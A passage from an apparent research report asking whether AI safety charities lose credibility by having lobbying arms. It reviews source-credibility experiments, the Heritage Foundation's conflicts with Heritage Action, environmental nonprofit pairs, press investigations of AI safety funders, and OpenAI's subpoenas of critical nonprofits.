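| Labor standards in banking | The bank workers' union | 5.8 | The association of private banks | 6.2 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cruz also found no significant relationship between how much politicians trusted the critic and how they rated the proposal. The politicians said they distrusted interest groups, but they didn't clearly give less weight to what the groups told them.

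That is weaker than showing that the source made no difference. With about 300 people split between two critics, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. On nuclear energy, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a gap of about one point on the ten-point scale. The banking result is also in the direction of a source effect, because the proposal scored lower when the more trusted union criticized it, although Cruz interprets this result as going in the opposite direction.

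The experiment also can't show how much the interest groups influenced politicians, because every politician read criticism from some source and there was no control group that read none. Cruz adds that the briefs may have been too short for politicians to notice the source, and that real lobbying is repeated, contested and aimed at votes rather than survey ratings.

### Why both results can hold

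When Cruz asked politicians directly about sources, they rated interest groups as less trustworthy, much as Doberstein's analysts rated think tanks and advocacy groups. The two experiments' results differ only because Cruz also asked whether the proposal was a good idea.

A reader can distrust an author and still accept the argument. Suppose a lobbying group tells an aide that a licensing bill has no exemption for university laboratories. The aide can check the bill, and if the group is right, its motives don't matter much. Cruz cites earlier experiments on ordinary citizens in which the arguments influenced opinion more than the identity of the interest group making them did.

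But much AI policy research makes claims that an aide can't check in this way. To check an estimate that licensing would cost a small developer $200,000 a year, she would have to examine the assumptions, and she doesn't have the time or, usually, the training. A report on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is even harder to check. The author's reputation probably matters most for claims like these, but none of the studies so far has compared claims that readers can check with claims they can't.

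The two experiments also used different kinds of sources. Doberstein compared one of Canada's best-known universities with think tanks whose politics were well known. In the housing brief, Cruz compared an academic with an invented organization. A small AI charity is closer to the invented organization, since many aides will know little about it except its name.

### Who gets the meeting

Congressional staff don't always call the people they trust most. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who became a Senate staffer, interviewed 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants for Issues in Science and Technology's *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (2025). Nearly all said they relied on party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists ahead of universities, think tanks and nonprofits. None named a scientist when asked where they would turn first on a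 scientific question.

Legislative staff were wary of their visitors. One legislative assistant complained that people came in all day with supposed crises and that 95% of the time "they're not telling the truth". Staff therefore relied on people they already knew, or friends of friends. This favors industry lobbyists, who keep coming back for years. One staffer with a strong science background suggested that scientists should invest more in lobbying.

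The lobbyist at a charity's advocacy arm is likely to know the aide better than the charity's analyst does, so the easiest way to get the charity's report read is for the lobbyist to deliver it. But the aide then learns that the two organizations are connected, which means the charity can't easily gain access to an office through its advocacy arm and also keep its distance from the arm with that office.

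Other research suggests that open advocacy doesn't put officials off. In *How can nonprofit policy advocacy influence policymakers?*, Brusseel, Raeymaeckers and Verschuere (2024) gave 706 municipal policymakers in Flanders, Belgium, descriptions of a campaign by a local welfare charity. The researchers varied whether the charity approached policymakers directly or indirectly, and whether professional staff or the people it served spoke for it. Policymakers generally said they would act on what the charity told them, and were slightly more likely to say so when it approached them directly or sent professionals.

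This result is encouraging for a charity that wants to meet with officials itself. It is less informative for a charity that wants to look neutral, because every version described a campaign. The policymakers might have been even more willing to act on a report from researchers who weren't campaigning for anything. A local official deciding about welfare services also faces much less organized opposition than a senator deciding about AI.

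LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes the only experiment here that concerns AI policy. In late 2021, two researchers at Purdue University and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, offering information about AI and inviting them to a webinar. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some described the think tank itself. The researchers measured legislators' interest by counting clicks, registrations and attendance.

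Emails containing expert information got 28% more engagement from legislators than emails about the think tank, and emails containing stories got 34% more. This suggests that neutrality alone doesn't earn a charity much attention. However, all of the emails came from the same think tank, so the results don't show whether legislators would have ignored the same emails from a lobbying group.

Access can also change as a subject becomes familiar. In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye studied who testified at congressional hearings between 1969 and 2021. Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when an issue was new to Congress, and think tanks and federal agencies made up a larger share as it matured. Dye argues that think tanks avoid problems Congress might never take up because they depend on donors who want to see an effect on policy. If AI follows this pattern, think tanks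 will get more invitations to testify in the coming years, whether or not committees come to trust them more.

### Charities that write bills

Ordinary Americans seem fairly relaxed about charities getting involved in legislation, unless someone attacks the bill. In summer 2016, researchers showed 591 Americans, recruited online, a made-up news story about a state senator who wanted to tie college funding to results such as graduation rates. Some readers weren't told who had drafted the bill. Others were told it was either the Gates Foundation or Complete College America, a charity that does research and advocacy on higher education. Half the stories also quoted a university president who opposed the bill.

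Without the criticism, either organization's involvement raised readers' ratings of the policy's importance by about half a point on a five-point scale, compared with naming no author. The Gates Foundation's involvement also raised ratings of how well the policy would work by two-thirds of a point. Complete College America's raised them by about a third of a point, though that result is less certain.

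When the university president objected, knowing of either organization's role no longer significantly improved readers' opinion of the policy or their support for the senator. Knowing of the Gates Foundation's role also made readers more inclined to agree that the senator was "bought and paid for by special interests". Complete College America didn't significantly increase that suspicion, but each group had only about 70 people, so the study could have missed a small increase.

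This is one of the more useful results for AI charities, because major AI bills always have opponents. A charity's good reputation may help a bill while few people are paying attention, but stop helping once opponents argue against it. The comparison between the two organizations also suggests that a rich and famous backer may attract more suspicion than a little-known policy group. If so, an AI charity with one very wealthy funder might be more vulnerable to opponents than its size would suggest.

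But the readers judged a policy and a senator rather than a piece of research, and they were younger, better educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole. An aide is also used to hearing from both sides, and would probably assume that a bill had critics even if the charity's report didn't mention them.

In *Public Views on the Politicization of Charities* (2025), a report from the charity watchdog Give.org, six in ten Americans agreed that charities are more involved in political issues than they were ten years ago. Older people were more likely than younger people to say that charities mainly promote good causes and not political agendas. The report doesn't treat advocacy as a problem, and people can see charities as political without distrusting them. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about how anyone would judge an AI charity's report, although it suggests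 that many readers no longer assume a charity is apolitical.

### Scientists who take sides

Experiments mostly suggest that advocacy harms the public's trust in scientists less than scientists often fear. In the summer of 2014, a team led by John Kotcher at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that the posts ranged from a plain finding about carbon dioxide levels to recommendations for specific policies. Participants then rated the credibility of Wilson and of scientists in general.

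Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and the loss was small. The other five posts, including one in favor of limiting emissions from coal plants, did not harm his credibility or his colleagues', according to PsyPost (2017). The researchers thought that people were reacting to nuclear power and not to advocacy in general. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher might lose no credibility by recommending safety tests for new models but lose some by calling for a ban on superintelligence.

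A more recent Dutch experiment found a small benefit from advocacy. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 adults in the Netherlands a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. The text had two versions, based on Pielke's roles. The science arbiter gave only the facts, while the issue advocate also told readers to remove their tiles and described removing his own.

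Readers rated the advocate's credibility at 5.3 on a seven-point scale and the arbiter's at 5.1. The advocate did better mainly because readers thought he cared more about society. The difference was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen an uncontroversial subject, garden tiles. Despite the higher score, the advocate's readers were no more likely than the arbiter's to feel called to action.

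Van Sebille and colleagues discuss earlier research on how advocacy affects people's views of scientists. In a 2021 study, Americans and Germans saw a climate scientist who supported specific policies as less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. In a 2012 study, people who expected only information trusted scientists less when the scientists tried to persuade them. Trust didn't fall when the scientists were open about their motives.

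The second finding matters a great deal for research charities paired with advocacy groups. When a charity calls itself an independent research organization, readers expect information. If they later learn that it shares directors and funders with a group lobbying for the report's main recommendation, they may feel misled even if every fact in the report is correct. Disclosing the advocacy arm on the first page would prevent the surprise, but it would also alert some readers to a reason for doubt that they might never have found themselves.

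Scientists start with an advantage over charity analysts. Dr. Wilson and the Dutch professor had academic or scientific credentials, and neither worked for an organization founded to change policy. Eos points out that readers might have reacted differently if the advocate had been an institution. An aide may think that the evidence persuaded a climate scientist to favor a carbon limit, but that an advocacy group hired its analyst because he already favored one.

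### What would a direct test look like?

Researchers could show readers the same report on AI licensing with one of three descriptions of its author: a research charity with no lobbying ties, the same charity with a sentence saying that an affiliated group lobbies for licensing, or a single organization that does both research and lobbying. The results would show whether separating research from lobbying protects the charity's credibility completely, partly or not at all.

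The researchers should ask separately how much readers trust the author, whether they believe particular claims, and whether they would meet the analyst. The claims should include one that readers can check against the bill and one that depends on the analyst's judgment. If having an advocacy arm makes claims less credible, the effect will probably fall mostly on the second kind.

Recruiting enough readers would be difficult. The researchers would need about 320 people per version, or 960 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.2 points in the Dutch experiment, if answers varied as much as they did there. The interview studies of congressional staff reached 16, 58 and 30 people. State legislators and their aides would be easier to recruit in large numbers, and the Purdue researchers have already run an AI policy experiment on all state legislators at once.

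A much smaller study could still find out whether disclosing an advocacy arm severely damages trust. If disclosure lowered trust by 1.2 points, the gap between neutral sources and interest groups in Chile, researchers would need only about 25 people for each version, even if answers varied considerably more than in the Dutch experiment. A sample of 75 congressional aides would be enough.

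## What happened at older think tanks with lobbying arms?

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, has been a charity since 1973 and has had an advocacy arm, Heritage Action, since 2010. The two are legally separate, but Heritage Action's campaigns contributed to the foundation's scholars losing access to House Republicans in 2013, and its stance on Ukraine led two foreign policy analysts to resign in 2022. A much larger walkout in December 2025 had mostly other causes.

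### The "wall" at Heritage

Heritage Foundation scholars had worked for decades with the Republican Study Committee, a caucus of conservative House members, and attended its weekly meeting. When Heritage created its lobbying arm, Heritage Action, it promised to keep the two legally separate, and its employees spoke of a "wall" between them. Blackman (2013), in *The Demise of the “Wall” Between the Heritage Foundation and Heritage Action*, quotes a National Journal report that Republicans had expected the separation to become less clear.

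In the summer of 2013, Heritage Action opposed a farm bill that House Republicans were trying to pass. The 172-member caucus responded by barring the charity's employees from its meeting. According to The Hagstrom Report's *National Journal* (2013), there had been earlier policy disputes, but the farm bill was the breaking point. The charity's researchers lost access largely because of a separate corporation's campaign.

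Other lawmakers also disregarded the separation between the Heritage Foundation and its lobbying arm, Heritage Action. Heritage Action rates members of Congress by how often they vote its way, and in January 2015 several Republicans complained about those ratings to Jim DeMint, the former senator who was then president of the charity (Political Wire's *GOP Lawmakers Confront Heritage Over Ratings* (2015)). The New Republic's *Heritage Foundation's Michael Needham Tears Apart Right Wing* (2013) observed that in Washington "Heritage" increasingly meant the lobbying arm rather than the think tank.

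Some critics doubt that Heritage's research had much of a reputation to lose. Callahan, in *The Atlantic's Weird Nostalgia for Heritage's Early Years*, says policy experts had spent decades debunking it. Even if he is right, the lobbying arm did a new kind of harm by alienating the Republican offices that had been the scholars' most receptive readers. But the harm was not permanent. In June 2026 the same caucus invited Heritage representatives to a meeting on the budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Group Convenes Budget Experts on Third Reconciliation Bill* (2026).

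### Who decided what about Ukraine?

Heritage has a "one-voice policy", much older than its lobbying arm, that requires all staff to take the same public position on any issue. *The Book That Explains the Heritage Foundation Meltdown* (Reason, 2026) cites former employees who said that under Edwin Feulner, a co-founder who ran Heritage for three decades, the experts on a subject debated it and settled on a position together.

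In spring 2022, Congress was considering a $40 billion aid package for Ukraine, which Russia had invaded in February. Luke Coffey, who directed Heritage's foreign policy center, was Heritage's lead analyst on Ukraine and had written papers urging more military support. The Dispatch's *Partisanship Over Policy at the Heritage Foundation* is the main account of what happened to him and is based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former Heritage employees.

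| Date in 2022 | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Coffey, at the charity | Called for an unrestricted flow of weapons to Ukraine |
| May 3 | The charity's budget director | Supported more aid, but wanted spending cuts to pay for it |
| May 10 | Coffey | Urged support for the package on Twitter, writing "Let's not blow it" |
| May 10 | Heritage Action | Urged House Republicans to oppose the package |
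| Within a day of Coffey's post | The charity's senior leaders | Ordered Coffey to delete the post, by his account |
| May 16 and 17 | The charity's president and a vice president | Opposed the package publicly |
| June 24 | The charity | Published a research brief criticizing the package |

Jessica Anderson, the arm's executive director, issued its statement. Coffey says nobody consulted him about it, and The Dispatch does not establish who approved it. But the order to delete his post came from the charity's own leaders. Coffey left about a month later. Alexis Mrachek, a Russia analyst, resigned in July. She said Heritage Action had broken the existing one-voice policy on Ukraine and created a new one "that I was not allowed to contradict".

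The arm did use some of the charity's research. A week before the arm's statement, Dickerson's *Congress Must Carefully Review Any Ukraine Spending Package* (2022) compared the president's original $33 billion request with the Justice Department's budget and with the combined budgets of three other agencies. Heritage Action's *Ukraine Aid Package Puts America Last* (2022) made the same comparisons with the larger package. In effect, the arm sided with Heritage's budget researchers against its foreign policy researchers. But Dickerson had asked Congress to review the request carefully and pay for it with cuts, not to vote it down.

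Heritage denied changing its position. James Carafano, who led its foreign policy team, told The Dispatch that Heritage still supported an independent Ukraine but wanted fiscally responsible bills. *No More Congressional Fire Drills* (Roberts, 2022) argued that members of Congress had voted on a rushed bill they could not amend, not on whether to help Ukraine. Kevin Roberts, the charity's president, also defended the one-voice policy. He said Heritage needs it because, unlike think tanks whose scholars disagree in public, it spends its resources on "effecting change in our world".

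Dickerson's article supports part of this defense by showing that the fiscal objection existed before the arm's campaign. But Heritage's reply does not explain why its lead analyst on Ukraine couldn't say that he favored the bill. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Roberts's remarks in a profile by The Hill (2023), which quotes him as acknowledging that the organization "blindsided D.C. policymakers" and in which he calls opposition to the aid "the Heritage position".

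Readers treated the lobbying arm's statement as the think tank's own. In *The Heritage Foundation Is Wrong on Ukraine*, French notes that the statement came from the sister organization, then uses it as evidence that the think tank had abandoned careful analysis. He evidently thought the legal separation made no difference.

The damage may have been limited to the subject of the campaign. According to Mediaite's *Conservative Clash*, a National Review writer who attacked a later Heritage campaign against Ukraine aid added that many of Heritage's reports still gave good information on the budget.

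### One president for both organizations

Roberts also became president of Heritage Action, probably in September 2023. That date appears in both Encounter Books' publisher page, *Kevin D. Roberts, PhD*, and the Washington Examiner's *Conservative think tanks jostle for influence months after Heritage Foundation exodus*. The Dispatch's *How the Heritage Foundation Sold Its Birthright* gives 2021, which would have put him in charge of the lobbying arm during the Ukraine dispute. Tax law allows a charity and its lobbying arm to share leaders.

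From then on, one person could set the arm's position on a bill and hold the charity's scholars to it. In Heritage Action's *Flawed Foreign Aid Package 'Almost Indistinguishable' from Failed Senate Effort* (April 2024), Roberts, as the arm's president, explained why it was urging a vote against another Ukraine bill. But the joint role formalized an existing practice, since Coffey's superiors had told him to delete his post sixteen months before Roberts took over the arm.

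Heritage's leaders also controlled what scholars said without any reported involvement from the lobbying arm. *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right* (Zerofsky, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which managers made Richard Reinsch, one of Roberts's first hires, remove a post criticizing a bill that JD Vance, then a senator, had co-sponsored. Reinsch said he later learned that Heritage had taken an ambivalent position on the bill to back Vance.

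### Which losses came from the arm?

In October 2025 Roberts released a video, for which he later apologized, defending the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had given a friendly interview to the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. In December Roberts told staff that most employees of the legal and economic centers were leaving immediately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Heritage staffers walk out amid latest strife at MAGA institution* (2025). Many joined Advancing American Freedom, a group founded by former Vice President Mike Pence. The Washington Examiner counted sixteen of them and Zerofsky eighteen.

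People who left gave several reasons, including antisemitism, misogyny, retaliation against employees who spoke up, and Heritage's retreat from free markets. *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving* (McCammon, 2025) reports that Heritage accused some of them of "disloyalty". Zerofsky interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, and her long account of the crisis never mentions Heritage Action. Josh Blackman, who had written in 2013 about the fallen wall between research and lobbying, resigned in 2025 and blamed Roberts in his resignation letter for making the Heritage brand "toxic".

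The departures between these two episodes are harder to classify. *A conservative think tank turns away from Reagan and toward Trump*, a newspaper column from September 2022, lists five more senior analysts, mostly Asia experts, who left after the two Russia specialists. Some former staff complained that political messaging had taken priority over policy, but the column doesn't connect each departure to the lobbying arm. In August 2023 Heritage's top defense expert, Thomas Spoehr, also resigned, as reported in *Heritage’s Top Defense Expert to Exit over Ukraine Stance*.

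| Loss | Main reason reported | Did the arm cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the House caucus, 2013 | The arm's opposition to the farm bill | Largely |
| Coffey and Mrachek, 2022 | The arm's stance on Ukraine, which the charity enforced | Yes, together with the charity's leaders |
| Five other senior analysts, 2022 | Not reported for each person | Unclear |
| Spoehr, 2023 | Heritage's stance on Ukraine | Partly, since the arm had taken that stance first |
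| Legal and economic staff, 2025 | The Carlson video and Roberts's leadership | Little sign of it |

Heritage's experience is weak evidence of how many people a lobbying arm will drive away. Between 2021 and mid-2026, 293 people left, but the public record explains only a few of the departures. Most of the evidence comes from former employees who were unhappy with Heritage, but it is strongest on Ukraine, where the lobbying arm's statement and the charity's own articles confirm the order of events.

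### Think tanks that let scholars disagree

By contrast, The Dispatch reports that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another conservative think tank, lets its scholars disagree with one another about policy and often encourages it, as do the Cato Institute and the Hudson Institute. The Washington Examiner judges that AEI kept its standing across much of the conservative movement by mostly staying out of factional fights. Coffey moved to Hudson, and Klon Kitchen, who had directed Heritage's technology center, went to AEI.

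AEI is a research charity with no advocacy arm, so its success can't show that a charity's research is safe beside one. But AEI has remained influential without a one-voice policy, which weakens Roberts's argument for having one.

### Pairs that lobby openly

At some environmental groups, by contrast, the lobbying organization is the public face of the pair, and the charity mainly raises tax-deductible money. This structure became more common partly because the IRS revoked the Sierra Club's charity status in 1966. People are unlikely to mistake such a group's staff for neutral analysts, so lobbying openly doesn't break a promise of neutrality to readers.

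*The Significance of 501(c) Status Among Environmental Nonprofits* (Kagan, 2022) compared nine of these pairs with 21 charities that had no lobbying arm. Kagan counted each pair as one group because the paired organizations shared staff and worked as a single unit. All 30 groups were involved in policy disputes over fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. They came from three larger surveys of people active in those disputes, conducted between 2015 and 2017. Two of the surveys were in Colorado and one was national. Researchers found people to survey through policy documents, news coverage and referrals, and between 28% and 47% of those contacted responded.

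In the surveys, each group reported which of seven activities it had done over the previous two years and rated its own effectiveness at each of those from 2 (not effective) to 4 (very effective).

| Activity | Charities that did it | Pairs that did it | Charities' effectiveness | Pairs' effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countering opponents' arguments | 100% | 100% | 2.93 | 3.23 |
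| Coordinating with allies | 90% | 100% | 3.38 | 3.49 |
| Informing the news media | 90% | 100% | 3.20 | 3.32 |
| Mobilizing the public | 86% | 100% | 3.17 | 3.43 |
| Informing government officials | 86% | 100% | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| Collaborating with opponents | 81% | 67% | 2.57 | 2.04 |
| Brokering agreements | 62% | 67% | 2.57 | 2.42 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. When Kagan combined participation and effectiveness into one score, the pairs did better at mobilizing the public and the charities did better at collaborating with opponents. Both results passed only a lenient test, which about one comparison in ten would pass by chance. Kagan made around twenty comparisons, so chance could easily have produced both.

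Kagan then looked for combinations of tax status, size, age and geographic reach that were associated with two of the activities. Both small local charities and large national 501(c)(4) groups mobilized the public. No tax status was necessary or sufficient for either activity.

The result on opponents is the most interesting one for a research charity. Kagan suggests that opponents may demonize 501(c)(4) groups and so avoid working with them, which would be a drawback of lobbying openly. But the gap in participation is tiny in absolute terms. Six of the nine pairs had collaborated with opponents, and one more would have brought their rate almost level with the charities'.

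The study has other limits. The groups rated themselves, and all of them were active advocates, so the study can't show how much a typical charity advocates. Kagan also didn't ask whether officials believed what the groups told them. Still, all nine pairs reported giving officials information, and on average they thought it had been moderately effective. By their own account, open lobbying doesn't seem to have stopped officials from listening to them.

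### How an arm gains control over research

A lobbying arm can damage research without funding or writing it. Heritage's lobbying arm took a position on the day of the House vote. The one-voice policy then required the charity's scholars to follow that position, and the charity's managers enforced it. None of this would appear in the two organizations' timesheets or invoices.

Lobbying moves faster than research, which makes this more likely. Heritage Action complained that the House had less than six hours to examine the Ukraine bill, but a lobbying group that wants to influence such a vote must choose its position just as quickly. Careful research takes weeks or months. If the charity and its lobbying arm must agree in public, the arm will often commit both before the analysts have finished.

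Delaying a study can work as well as vetoing it, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Suppose an AI policy charity finishes a study three weeks before a Senate vote on licensing frontier models. The study finds that licensing would cost small developers far more than the bill's supporters have claimed. The charity's director, who also runs its lobbying arm, asks for another round of review and publishes the study a month later. The study is entirely accurate, but senators vote without seeing it.

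The subsequent-use rule does little to discourage such delays, because the lobbying arm would not attach a call to action to a report that hurts its campaign.

A firewall that kept anyone who works for the arm from blocking or delaying research could prevent both problems, but the charity would also need to let its analysts contradict the arm in public. Opponents of a bill would then quote the charity's analysts against the arm's lobbyists, which Heritage has long refused to accept. But an analyst who has publicly disagreed with the arm and kept her job can give a skeptical aide much better evidence of her independence than the fact that the charity and the arm are separately incorporated.

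## Do critics of AI safety groups treat the arms as one?

Critics of AI safety groups mostly attack the groups' donors, ideology and staff careers, and seldom mention lobbying arms. House Republicans shut out the Heritage Foundation's scholars over something its lobbying arm had done, but the main press investigations of AI safety groups don't treat a charity and its lobbying arm as one in this way. They tend instead to ignore the boundary between a donor and the organizations it funds.

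### Politico and the Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its main subject was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon has no lobbying arm. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

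The article based its case on who paid the fellows, where they worked, what their funder believed and which companies it had ties to. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, wanted the government to license advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The funder, Open Philanthropy, was close to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good, many of whose members fear that AI could wipe out humanity. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a rival AI company. Critics argued that licensing would protect both companies from smaller competitors.

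Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk or steer them to particular offices. In a 2022 document that Politico had found, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that it didn't expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than start-ups.

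David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, compared Horizon to a hypothetical "ostensibly arm's-length foundation" that paid foreign policy experts to work in Congress on behalf of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. He thought Horizon's separate incorporation might be a way to hide the connection, and he wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

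Politico also examined RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. A RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, had written a detailed proposal for licensing AI and, by his own account, shared it with about 40 congressional staff. When he sent it to a network of policy groups, he asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis and that the proposal wasn't final. Sharing the proposal with congressional staff may have been direct lobbying, but Politico focused more on who funded RAND and didn't raise that question.

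The article named the Center for AI Safety as the organizer of the 2023 statement on extinction and the recipient of a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy. It didn't mention the Center's Action Fund, which had registered to lobby Congress the month before the article appeared. The registration could have helped the reporter trace hidden influence on AI bills, but perhaps it was too recent for the reporter to have noticed.

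### The Washington Examiner's investigations

The conservative Washington Examiner returned to Horizon in late 2025 with similar complaints and more recent figures. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also noted that Horizon's co-founder and one of its directors had both worked at a Georgetown University think tank whose founder, Jason Matheny, later ran RAND and sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board.

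The article's main policy example was export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The article shows that the fellow had the opportunity to influence the bill, but not that the fellow did so. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute added that the fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

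The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) traced Humans First, the conservative campaign for limits on AI, to a project of the Center for AI Safety and to early money from Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, said that someone had changed "the wrapper on a product" to sell regulation to the right. Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First, replied that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had not given to the Center for several years, that the campaign had split from the Center before she joined, and that it had taken no money from him.

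Schachtel and others treated separate organizations as one in this case, but they used a charity and its former donor to discredit a campaign. A research charity with a lobbying arm has the opposite worry, that people will use its campaigning to discredit its research. The article doesn't mention that Humans First has both a charity and a 501(c)(4) group.

The article cites lobbying as evidence of deception. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group aligned with President Trump, claimed that the effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years and had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". That total is a poor guide to what AI safety groups spend. According to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the same report put combined gifts to candidates, "dark money" groups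 and AI safety organizations at $611 million, about a tenth of the total. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, calls the Post's presentation deceptive.

The newspaper's September 2026 investigation, by Crozier, was again about backers, this time allies of Anthropic. Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, as part of "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". Its evidence included the political views of METR's chief executive, who it said had advocated open borders, and METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. An advocacy arm is supposed to prevent such attacks on analysts' neutrality, but the critics drew this one from a person's opinions and a partner's funding.

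Some AI safety groups are plainly not working for Anthropic. In November 2026, before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), makes it hard to describe the whole field as one network serving the company. The announcement is not evidence of how independent the Center is of its own Action Fund. The charity attacked Anthropic in its own name, and its website lists advocacy alongside research among its projects.

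### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also tried to find out who funded its critics, but it could use subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents that reporters can't issue. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing him of a "fake takeover bid" meant to disrupt its future. During the lawsuit, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure as a for-profit business.

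*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) lists the subpoena recipients as Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. They had very little in common as organizations. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had one employee, while the San Francisco Foundation is a grantmaker that wanted the state to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The Future of Life Institute has a 501(c)(4) group, but Field's account of its subpoena doesn't mention that.

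OpenAI demanded information about much more than Musk. It asked the Midas Project for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for its documents about OpenAI's governance. A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety information, and OpenAI wanted Encode's communications about the bill, including any about its "potential impact on OpenAI".

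OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the company's reasons for the subpoenas in public posts. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and, in Kwon's view, had not fully disclosed its funding, which raised "legitimate questions about what is going on" (Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Other recipients had also opposed the restructuring, so Musk might in theory have been backing them too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon added that companies in litigation routinely use subpoenas and have sheriffs serve them, and that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 but not opposed it.

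The recipients thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said he would happily have answered a question about Musk. In a public post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that OpenAI had instead effectively asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, a manager at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

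Kwon's explanation accounts for some of the demands much better than others. If Musk had secretly paid for a group's campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, that could have mattered to a lawsuit between him and the company. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state transparency bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that even the questions about Musk's funding were relevant, because the suspected links were so speculative.

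### What OpenAI found out about the funding

Nobody has published evidence that Musk paid for these groups' campaigns. The closest connection on record is indirect. Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Encode says Musk doesn't fund it and that it has never spoken to him. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 in the previous year, as its public tax filing would have shown.

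OpenAI's weakest lead concerned the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose chair lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place. OpenAI suspected a link to Musk's car company, but the owners, an elderly couple, explained that they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

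OpenAI's attorney, Ann O'Leary, described a broader search for funders with stakes in competitors. Futurism reports that these could include Moskovitz and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, because both had invested in Anthropic. By that standard, OpenAI could have suspected nearly any group with a grant from Moskovitz's organizations, whether it was a research charity, a lobbying group or both.

Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI complained to California's political ethics regulator that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity had broken state lobbying law and had hidden ties to Musk. The coalition had supported a bill that could have obstructed OpenAI's restructuring. The complaint was about the coalition's own lobbying, not a sister organization's.

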